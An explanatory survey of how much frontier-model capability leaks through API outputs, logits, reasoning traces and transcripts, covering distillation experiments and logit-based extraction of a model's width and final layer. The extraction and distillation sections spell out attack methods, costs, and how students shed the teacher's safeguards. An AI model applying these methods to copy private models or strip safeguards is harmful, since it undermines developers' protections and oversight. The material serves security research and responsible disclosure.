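# How much frontier AI capability leaks through outputs, scaffolds and transcripts rather than weights

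## What a frontier model exposes besides its weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of learned numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API, the interface through which customers send requests and receive outputs. Other developers release what are usually called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

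A rival who collects enough of a private model's answers can train another model to produce similar ones without stealing the weights. Transcripts of the model at work and the software around it can also reveal something valuable. How much capability leaks in these ways is an empirical question, and the experiments on it are easy to misread.

### What gets out, and who sees it

An artefact here is anything copyable that a model or its developer produces. Weights are one kind, and the others range from a single reply to the engineers' working knowledge.

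| Artefact | What it is | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The text or code a model returns to a request | The customer, and anyone the customer shows |
| Logits | The scores a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one | The provider; some APIs return figures for the few likeliest tokens |
| Reasoning traces | The step-by-step text a model writes before its answer | The provider; with an open-weight model, anyone who runs it |
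| Reasoning summaries | A short account of a hidden trace | Customers of some providers |
| Agent transcripts | The full record of a piece of work, with tool calls and their results | The provider and the customer, usually without the raw reasoning |
| Prompts | Standing instructions that come ahead of the user's request | Whoever wrote them, and the model's provider |
| Scaffolds | Software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts | The builder, and users where it runs on their machines |
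| Training know-how | Data recipes, grading methods, settings, records of what failed | Laboratory staff, and readers of whatever they publish |

Logits hold far more information than text because they show how the model ranked every possible token, not only the one it picked. Providers limit access to them. For example, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's earlier o-series reasoning models lists log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities computed from logits) as unsupported. Researchers have used such scores to recover part of a model's weights, which gives providers another reason to be cautious.

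Access to reasoning is narrower still. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest models. Either way, they pay for the full reasoning, so they can estimate its length from the bill but can't see what the model wrote. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, that company's API also hides reasoning tokens but bills for them.

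Transcripts can contain reasoning that their owner cannot read. Anthropic's API attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning trace to each response, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. A leaked transcript would include that copy, but on four recent models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API discards the encrypted reasoning unless it comes from the account that created it or from a linked one. Even without the reasoning, a transcript shows which files an agent opened, which commands it ran, what went wrong and how it recovered.

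A copier can attach prompts and scaffolds to a different model and get whatever performance gain they offer the same day, without training anything. Answers, traces and transcripts can also be given to a model as examples, but they are mainly useful to a copier as training data.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone copying a model this way first collects prompts, and the student will learn mostly about whatever those prompts cover. The copier then sends them to the teacher and stores the responses, discarding refusals and perhaps answers that fail some check. Finally, the copier fine-tunes the student, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, in this case the stored responses.

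The amount of output used can be modest. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,000 prompts for most of its experiments. The teacher model's answers totalled 9.7 million tokens, and the students were open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters.

During fine-tuning the student receives a prompt together with the opening tokens of the teacher's answer, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula, the loss, then turns the student's error into a number. For text alone the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss:

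L(text) = −(1/T) Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to each of those tokens. The loss is small when these probabilities are high. The training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next batch of answers.

A copier who could see the teacher's probabilities, p, would have a better target. The loss would then compare the two models on every token v in the vocabulary at every position:

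L(full) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log q(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose three tokens are possible at some point in an answer. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the full loss at that position is 1.20. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have the lowest possible loss, 0.90. A copier with only the text sees one sampled token. This is most likely the first token, for which the loss is 0.69, and that figure doesn't show that the student badly underrates the second token. If the teacher continued from the same point many times, the text losses would average out at 1.20. Both methods therefore favour the same student, but text gives a noisier training signal. In practice, long answers almost never pass through the same point twice, so the copier has to rely on the student to generalise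 from similar points.

Most APIs do not reveal the model's whole output distribution. Matching that distribution is also awkward when the teacher and student split text into tokens differently. Laboratories can train a student to match the full distribution of their own models, while outsiders who distil a private model generally have to work from the text it produces.

### Why outputs are a lesser prize than weights

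A thief who takes the weights has the entire model at once, including its logits and raw reasoning. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) notes that people can use and modify downloaded weights without the original developer's oversight. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. The institute is describing deliberate releases, but a theft would have the same effect on any copy the thief controlled.

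Outputs give a copier much less than weights do. They cover only what someone thought to ask, and to train on them the copier also needs a capable base model and the computing power to fine-tune it. The provider can also cut off further outputs by closing accounts or changing what the API returns, whereas a developer cannot take back leaked weights.

The copier, though, keeps the answers it has already collected and can use them to train a stronger base model next year. The student model also lacks the teacher's safeguards, the refusal training and filters meant to stop harmful use, unless its new owner adds some. Anthropic gives this as a reason for guarding its models' reasoning. Continuing API access has one advantage over stolen weights, because it gives the copier each new model as it comes out rather than only the one that was stolen. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the same student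 improved more with each newer teacher from Anthropic and from OpenAI.

### Measuring how much ability moved

A common measure is the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between student and teacher that training closes:

PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

The performance gap recovered is (F − W) / (S − W), where W is the student's score before training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the teacher's score. On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the student solves 40 before training on the teacher's answers and 60 afterwards, while the teacher solves 80. The performance gap recovered is then (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 50%.

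The figure doesn't show which problems the student gained, and they may well be the easier ones. It becomes unstable when the two models start close together. If the student had begun at 78, one more lucky answer would count as recovering half the gap. The figure can also exceed 100% if S comes from an older model than the one that taught the student, and Kaunismaa and colleagues report about 180% on one task for that reason. Their results also depended on the grading method. The same trained student recovered 39% of the gap when a strong model compared answers in detail and 62% when the grader counted technical keywords.

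Even a well-measured rise in the student's score can have several explanations. The student may have gained a new ability and can now solve problems it could not have solved before in any number of attempts. It may have already had the ability but often refused, rambled or stopped early, and needed the training only to use it reliably, which researchers call elicitation. Or it may have picked up the teacher's style. Longer, tidier and more confident answers can score higher without being more correct.

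Style is the easiest of these to test for, but a careless grader can go badly wrong, as Kaunismaa and colleagues show in chemistry, where one wrong temperature or solvent can ruin a procedure. When they planted realistic errors in good answers, keyword counting lowered the score in about a tenth of cases and detailed comparison in about half. Simply preferring the longer answer agreed with human experts 72% of the time, compared with 75% for keyword counting. The researchers therefore held answer length steady. They also trained the same student on the teacher's answers in neighbouring fields, which were similar in length and layout. Answers about biology or inorganic chemistry recovered between 7% and 17% of the gap, while answers from the branch of organic chemistry closest to the test recovered 34%. Some of the smaller gain may be real knowledge that carried over, so style can account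 for only a minor part of the larger one.

It is harder to tell whether training on a teacher's answers elicited an ability the student already had or gave it a new one. One check is to give the student many attempts at each problem before that training, and another is to train it on its own answers instead. If either brings it up to the score it reached with the teacher's answers, the ability was already there. If neither does, the ability may still have been there, because a strong teacher's answers might bring out knowledge that the student's own answers could not. The terms are also used loosely. The chemistry paper has "eliciting" in its title, but its text describes the aim as transferring the frontier model's scientific capabilities.

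A laboratory deciding what to protect has good reason to care whether training on its model's outputs taught the student model something new or only brought out what it already had. The difference doesn't matter to someone who ends up with a more dangerous model either way. But if the training only brought out existing capabilities, other material might have worked as well, and guarding the outputs protects less than one would infer from the student's raw score.

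### The two comparisons

An experiment on leakage therefore needs two baselines: the student before training, which the formula already includes, and the same student after a similar amount of training on material available without the frontier model. In the invented example, suppose that training on textbooks would have taken the student from 40 problems to 50, while the teacher's answers took it to 60. Only 10 of the 20 extra problems then depend on access to the teacher. That is a quarter of the original gap, compared with the half that the plain formula gives.

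Kaunismaa and colleagues ran two versions of this second baseline. In one, the student trained on 7.1 to 8.9 million tokens of answers it had written itself. In the other, it trained on 14 million tokens of open chemistry textbooks. Both versions produced losses or small gains, well short of what the teacher's answers achieved, which is good evidence that the teacher contributed something the training procedure alone did not. The textbook comparison is weaker because it changes the format as well as the source. The student read the textbooks as running text and the teacher's answers as replies to prompts. The researchers also ran a fairer test on a smaller scale, with textbook passages turned into prompts and replies.

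A more demanding baseline than either is to use the best open-weight model as the teacher. Anyone with the hardware can run it, collect as many answers as they like, and read its raw reasoning and full logits. A leak from a private model adds only what a student model couldn't learn from the open one, which depends on how far ahead the private model is.

### How far ahead the private models are

Private models currently lead open-weight models by about three months on general tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available private model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on an index of overall capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*,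 a collection by the AI research group Epoch AI, includes estimates that the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag looks longer in hacking, one of the skills that worry governments most. In July 2026 AISI put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months. These come from different tests, so they do not establish that the gap has widened again, but some widening would not be surprising. Two private models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its July figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Kimi K3, which came out in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier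 models in preliminary tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

A lag in months is a rough measure, and some comparisons find it shorter in hacking than overall. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about 8 months behind across a range of subjects, while AISI found it 5 months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, level with a 6-month-old private model overall and with a 4-month-old one at hacking.

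All these estimates use models that the public can buy, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves. The estimates also reflect anything the makers of open-weight models may have learned from frontier outputs, which American laboratories allege was a great deal. Without that learning, the lag would presumably be longer. Given both cautions, a perfect copy of the best public model would save someone who already runs Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months of waiting on general tasks, and perhaps twice that on hacking. Transcripts from an unreleased model could be worth considerably more.

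## Recovering part of a model's weights through its API

A model's weights determine every number its API returns, so in principle enough outputs could reveal the weights. This works in practice for small models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied simple models almost exactly through the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML. The researchers had trained these models in their own accounts as stand-ins for real targets.

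Their easiest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The services returned p with high precision. Anyone who knows p can undo the conversion, which leaves a linear equation:

w·x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

The customer chose the input x, so the only unknowns are the d weights in w and the constant β. If the input is a single number, a probability of 0.73 at x = 0 means β is about 1, and a probability of 0.95 at x = 1 then means w is about 2. In general, d + 1 queries are enough. The researchers needed 41 on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service.

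A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because its equations are not linear. The researchers adjusted a copy step by step until its probabilities matched the ones they had collected. The copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs with 2,225 queries, and on 99.96% with 11,125 queries, or five per parameter.

At that rate a model with 70 billion parameters would take 350 billion queries. The bigger obstacle is that fitting a copy this way is a form of distillation, which in a large network can settle on quite different weights that give similar answers. Later attacks recovered exact weights by changing the input very slightly and measuring how the output changed. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains why those attacks fail on language models. The input is a string of tokens, which an attacker can't change by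 a tiny amount. The models also contain components that the attacks can't handle, they are orders of magnitude larger than anything researchers had extracted, and their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

### The last layer

Carlini and colleagues got somewhere by starting at the output end. The early layers of a language model turn the prompt into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. A final matrix W then turns that vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

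z = W · g(prompt)

Here g stands for all the earlier layers. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns, and the vocabulary is much larger than the width h. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of the first LLaMA models ranged from 4,096 to 8,192.

A toy model with three tokens and a width of two might have a W whose third row is the sum of the other two. Three prompts might then give the logits (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (4, −1, 3). An outsider who sees only these numbers can notice that the third logit is always the sum of the first two, so the outputs all lie on a plane. Similarly, a real model's logit vectors have perhaps 100,000 entries but lie in a subspace with only h dimensions.

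To find h, the researchers put the logit vectors from many random prompts into a table and computed its singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. With perfect arithmetic, only h of these values would be above zero. Rounding makes the rest tiny instead of zero, so the values drop sharply after the first h. On five of six open-weight models, the method found h to within one. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 dimensions.

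The same calculation yields W·G, the final matrix W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. Linear algebra alone can't determine G, because a model with W·G as its final matrix and correspondingly transformed hidden vectors would produce identical logits.

No commercial API returned complete logits, but OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers could assemble the full logit vector by using the bias to raise a few tokens at a time into the top five, then correcting for it. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five models that were available in January 2024.

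| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The matrices recovered from ada and babbage were nearly identical to the real ones after the researchers corrected for G. The researchers did not recover the other three matrices, to protect the weights, and they later deleted their data.

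The post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), published alongside the paper, describes how providers responded after the researchers warned them in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted requests that combine a logit bias with log probabilities. This made the attack considerably more expensive but still possible, because a customer with only a logit bias can slowly infer logits from which token the model outputs. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

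### What logits reveal about a model's identity

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and were more interested in using it to check up on providers. Each model has its own W and therefore its own subspace of possible logits. These subspaces barely overlap, so one complete logit vector is enough to tell which of several known models produced it, even without the prompt. In a test on a small open-weight model, an output matched the checkpoint that produced it and none of the earlier or later checkpoints.

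A customer could use this to detect unannounced updates. If the logits for a fixed prompt change while the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the provider has retrained the final matrix. The test could also catch a company that passes off someone else's open-weight model as its own. A matching subspace would be strong evidence of this, but a mismatch would be only weak evidence against it.

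Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under $1,000. The singular values dropped at about 4,600, but they guessed the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and any corrupted outputs would inflate the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion per token. Carlini and colleagues had measured the exact width of a slightly earlier version but had agreed not to publish it.

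### How little one layer is worth

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the final matrix has 100,000 × 4,096 = 409.6 million parameters. That is about 0.6% of a model with 70 billion parameters, though a model that size would usually be wider. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its final matrix has 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total. The share tends to fall as models grow, because the final matrix grows in proportion to the width, while the matrices in the other layers grow roughly with the square of the width.

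Even 1.5% overstates the thief's gain, because W does nothing useful by itself. The earlier layers process the question and work out an answer, and W only converts the result into scores for tokens. Without those layers, the thief has no hidden vectors to multiply by W. Putting the matrix into another model wouldn't help, because that model's hidden vectors encode information differently and the unknown G scrambles the stolen matrix further. The thief could train the model and the matrix to work together, but any open-weight model already comes with a final matrix that works with its other layers.

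Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of recovering this layer, but the width gives competitors a hint about the model's size and therefore its running cost.

The logits themselves may be more useful as training material than the matrix. Once a customer has mapped the subspace, about h of the logits for a new prompt determine the rest. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would cut the requests needed for a complete set of logits from 20,000 to 800. Those 800 requests still cover only one token position, whereas one ordinary request returns a whole answer to train on. According to *SODA* (2026), distillation from GPT-5 or Claude needs only such answers.

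### Attempts to get further

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer, W, because it relies on that layer being linear and the earlier layers are not. Published work from 2025 and 2026 has refined what an attacker can learn about the final layer, but it hasn't recovered a second layer through the API of a complete language model.

Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the final multiplication, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Finding that ellipsoid would narrow down G and so reveal more about the final layer's parameters. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) found the ellipsoid for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of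 the width, so a model twice as wide takes 64 times as long. For a model on the scale of 70 billion parameters, they estimate that the queries would cost over $16 million and, by a rough extrapolation, that the computation would take thousands of years.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so earlier methods could not find that constant. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers it by using rounding. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and this can change which of two biased tokens scores higher. Under the right conditions, at most 52 requests reveal the exact logits of a pair of tokens. Chen and Gong used this to recover the whole final matrix of one small model, again up to a linear transformation. The matrix had 512 rows and 64 columns, or about 33,000 parameters. The method requires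 an API that accepts a logit bias.

Most commercial providers have withdrawn that feature and now show a log probability only for the token the model picked, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and found that 164 returned log probabilities, most often for 20 tokens at a time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini API withheld log probabilities while its Vertex AI platform supplied them for the same family of models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log probabilities to infer the number format in which GPT-4o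 and several other models produce their logits.

Ellis and colleagues tested what an outsider could still learn under the tightest of these restrictions. By sampling the same prompts many times and timing the responses, they estimated the widths of 32 open-weight models with an average error of 23%. For models above 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. They recovered no weights. A typical estimate took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. By comparison, finding the exact width of babbage cost $2 in early 2024.

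Researchers have recovered inner layers, but only with access that an ordinary customer lacks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers the weights of a feed-forward block, one of the main components of a transformer, by sending inputs directly into the block and reading its direct outputs. A customer can't do this with a complete model because other layers sit on both sides of the block. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a transformer's weights from a private computation system that exposes the model's intermediate values in shuffled order. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover attention weights in a "somewhat simplified setting", without immediate implications.

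Results on much simpler networks also give little reason to expect a breakthrough from text alone. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that when a network returns only a label, with no scores, one necessary step of exact extraction becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose a way to reduce the difficulty, but for the same kind of simple network.

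A method that copied a model's behaviour without recovering its weights would worry laboratories more. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that low-dimensional structure extends beyond single tokens to tables of logits for many prompts and continuations, which are also approximately low-rank. This let the researchers generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

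Golowich, Liu and Shetty then proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) that an algorithm can learn such a model from logit queries, using resources that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the approximation improves quickly as the rank increases, but in the model they measured, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. Their demonstration copied a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, and the copy wrote readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The algorithm also needs the complete logits for every query.

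## Training on a stronger model's answers and visible reasoning

Any customer can collect the text a frontier model produces, but cannot access its inner layers. How much ability another model can gain from training on that text depends heavily on whether it includes the frontier model's reasoning. The imitation chatbots of 2023 were trained on finished answers and mainly learned the teacher model's style. From early 2025, researchers trained student models on full reasoning traces, and the students' scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply.

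### The chatbots of 2023

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, an early imitation of an OpenAI model. They had the OpenAI model write about 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them. By their account, the data cost under $500 and the training under $100. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods, puts the dataset at about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 per prompt. Similar chatbots soon followed, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

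Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. These had 1.5, 7 or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Most of the data was free because ChatGPT users had already posted it online. The researchers gathered about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels.

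About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitations trained on general conversations never beat the original LLaMA, and they did worse on some. Adding more conversations didn't help.

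The crowd workers were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student's answer about a machine-learning algorithm had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong.

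Narrower imitation worked much better. For a second dataset, the researchers took ten trivia questions with answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same vein. They then tested the students on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Student | Before training | After general conversations | After 6,000 trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
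| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The larger student recovered 64% of the gap to ChatGPT this way, and the smaller one 36%. Some of that gain may have come from practice at giving short answers. Trivia from any source could have provided that practice, but the researchers didn't test other sources.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation. Scores rose steadily with the size of the LLaMA base model but not with the number of conversations used for fine-tuning. In their view, fine-tuning mostly trains a model to use its existing knowledge, and matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take a dataset closer in scale to the one used for its original training. They also found that imitation models became less toxic because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. An imitation model can therefore acquire some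 of the original's safety behavior if its training data includes the refusals.

### What visible reasoning adds

A reasoning trace includes most of the work that a finished answer leaves out, such as failed attempts, contradictions, backtracking and checks. By early 2025, users could see full traces from several models, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ and an experimental version of Google's Gemini. Student models could be trained on these traces with the same cross-entropy loss as before, but with far more text for each problem. RLHF Book estimates that OpenThoughts3, a large trace dataset, has about 10 billion tokens for 1.2 million prompts. That is over 8,000 tokens per prompt, more than 40 times as many as in Alpaca's data.

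*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of material. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 4,600 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and, separately, on ordinary worked solutions from a public dataset. One test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American high-school competition. The original model solved 16.7% of them. It solved 40.0% after training on the traces and 13.3% after training on the ordinary solutions.

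Training also changed the length of the students' answers. On AIME, the original model wrote 825 tokens on average, the student trained on ordinary solutions wrote 687, and the student trained on traces wrote 15,902. Much of what the last student learned from the traces was to work longer on hard problems.

The worked solutions in this comparison came from a different source than the traces, but another experiment by Li and colleagues makes it unlikely that this explains the difference. They deleted all the reasoning steps from QwQ's traces and kept its final solutions, which still explained the answer step by step. Training on these solutions alone lowered the student's average over four mathematics tests from 56.7 to 49.5, whereas training on the complete traces raised it to 66.3.

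Finished answers can still be useful in some domains. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments, student models improved a good deal at chemistry after training on a teacher's answers. This is plausibly because a detailed procedure contains most of what the student needs to learn, while a polished proof leaves out how anyone found it.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment with traces, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It then used R1 to produce about 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) on them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 of the samples involved reasoning, and the rest covered writing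 and other general tasks.

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, not far below R1's 79.8%. Even the smallest student scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then leading models without long reasoning traces. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the smallest student scored only 33.8%, compared with Claude's 65.0%. It had learned to work through competition mathematics but still knew far less science than Claude.

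DeepSeek also tested whether a model of this size could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on math, programming and science problems.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Training on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
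| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

This comes close to the second baseline that a study of leakage needs, which is the same student trained without the stronger model. DeepSeek didn't give the base model's starting score, but *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 26.7% on AIME. From that starting point, training on R1's outputs closed about 86% of the gap to R1, and reinforcement learning alone closed 38%. A little over half of the student's gain therefore depended on a stronger teacher.

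The split might look different with another reinforcement learning recipe. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME results. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard chat version. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. It added that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

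### From 1,000 examples to 1.2 million

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the smallest set of traces that would work. They sent 59,029 questions to Gemini's experimental thinking model and stored its reasoning and answers. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

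Training raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0% and on GPQA Diamond from 49.0% to 56.6%. Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME, so training alone closed 70% of the gap. The researchers raised the student's AIME score further, to 56.7%, by making it continue whenever it would have stopped reasoning early. Training on all 59,000 traces took 56 times as much compute and gave 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than training on the small set.

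The selection mattered a great deal, since 1,000 random examples yielded only 36.7%. The researchers needed Gemini's traces for some 59,000 questions to choose the best 1,000, so "1,000 examples" understates what they took from the model.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset of reasoning traces, most of them with 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter student model. Collecting 16 answers to each question was a good way to enlarge a dataset. Questions from one or two excellent sources worked better than a wide mixture. Removing wrong answers made no significant difference. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests.

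Their final dataset had 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B. The student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over 12 tests, compared with 24.0% for the original Qwen model. On AIME 2025, which the researchers had kept out of their earlier experiments, the score rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of specialist knowledge, it fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

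The AIME 2024 results of these projects line up as follows:

| Student | Examples | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | Gemini | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 32 billion | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek, 32 billion | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | Not given | 72.6% |
| Guha and colleagues, 7 billion | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | 15.0% | 69.0% |

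Small differences in this table mean little. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the first two teams' scores for the same starting model differ by three problems. Scores on other tests vary even more with the set-up. DeepSeek reported 49.1% on GPQA Diamond for its 7-billion-parameter student, while Guha and colleagues measured the same model at 33.2%. Their own student beat it by 20.5 points, but the lead would be less than 5 points using DeepSeek's figure. These effects are far too small to explain the gains on AIME.

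Most of this ability came from R1 and QwQ, which are open-weight models, rather than leaking from a private one. Only Muennighoff and colleagues used a private teacher, Gemini, and they later built a better student by replacing its traces with R1's. So in early 2025, a copier who wanted a model that could reason about mathematics had little need for a private teacher.

### Whether traces teach or only elicit

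Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that their student model could already reason, because its pretraining had covered trillions of tokens and 1,000 examples seemed too few to add much. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that the team behind LIMO, another small dataset of reasoning traces, took the same view.

Li and colleagues damaged the traces in various ways to test what their student model was learning. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

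| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Intact traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that ended in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| Every digit replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
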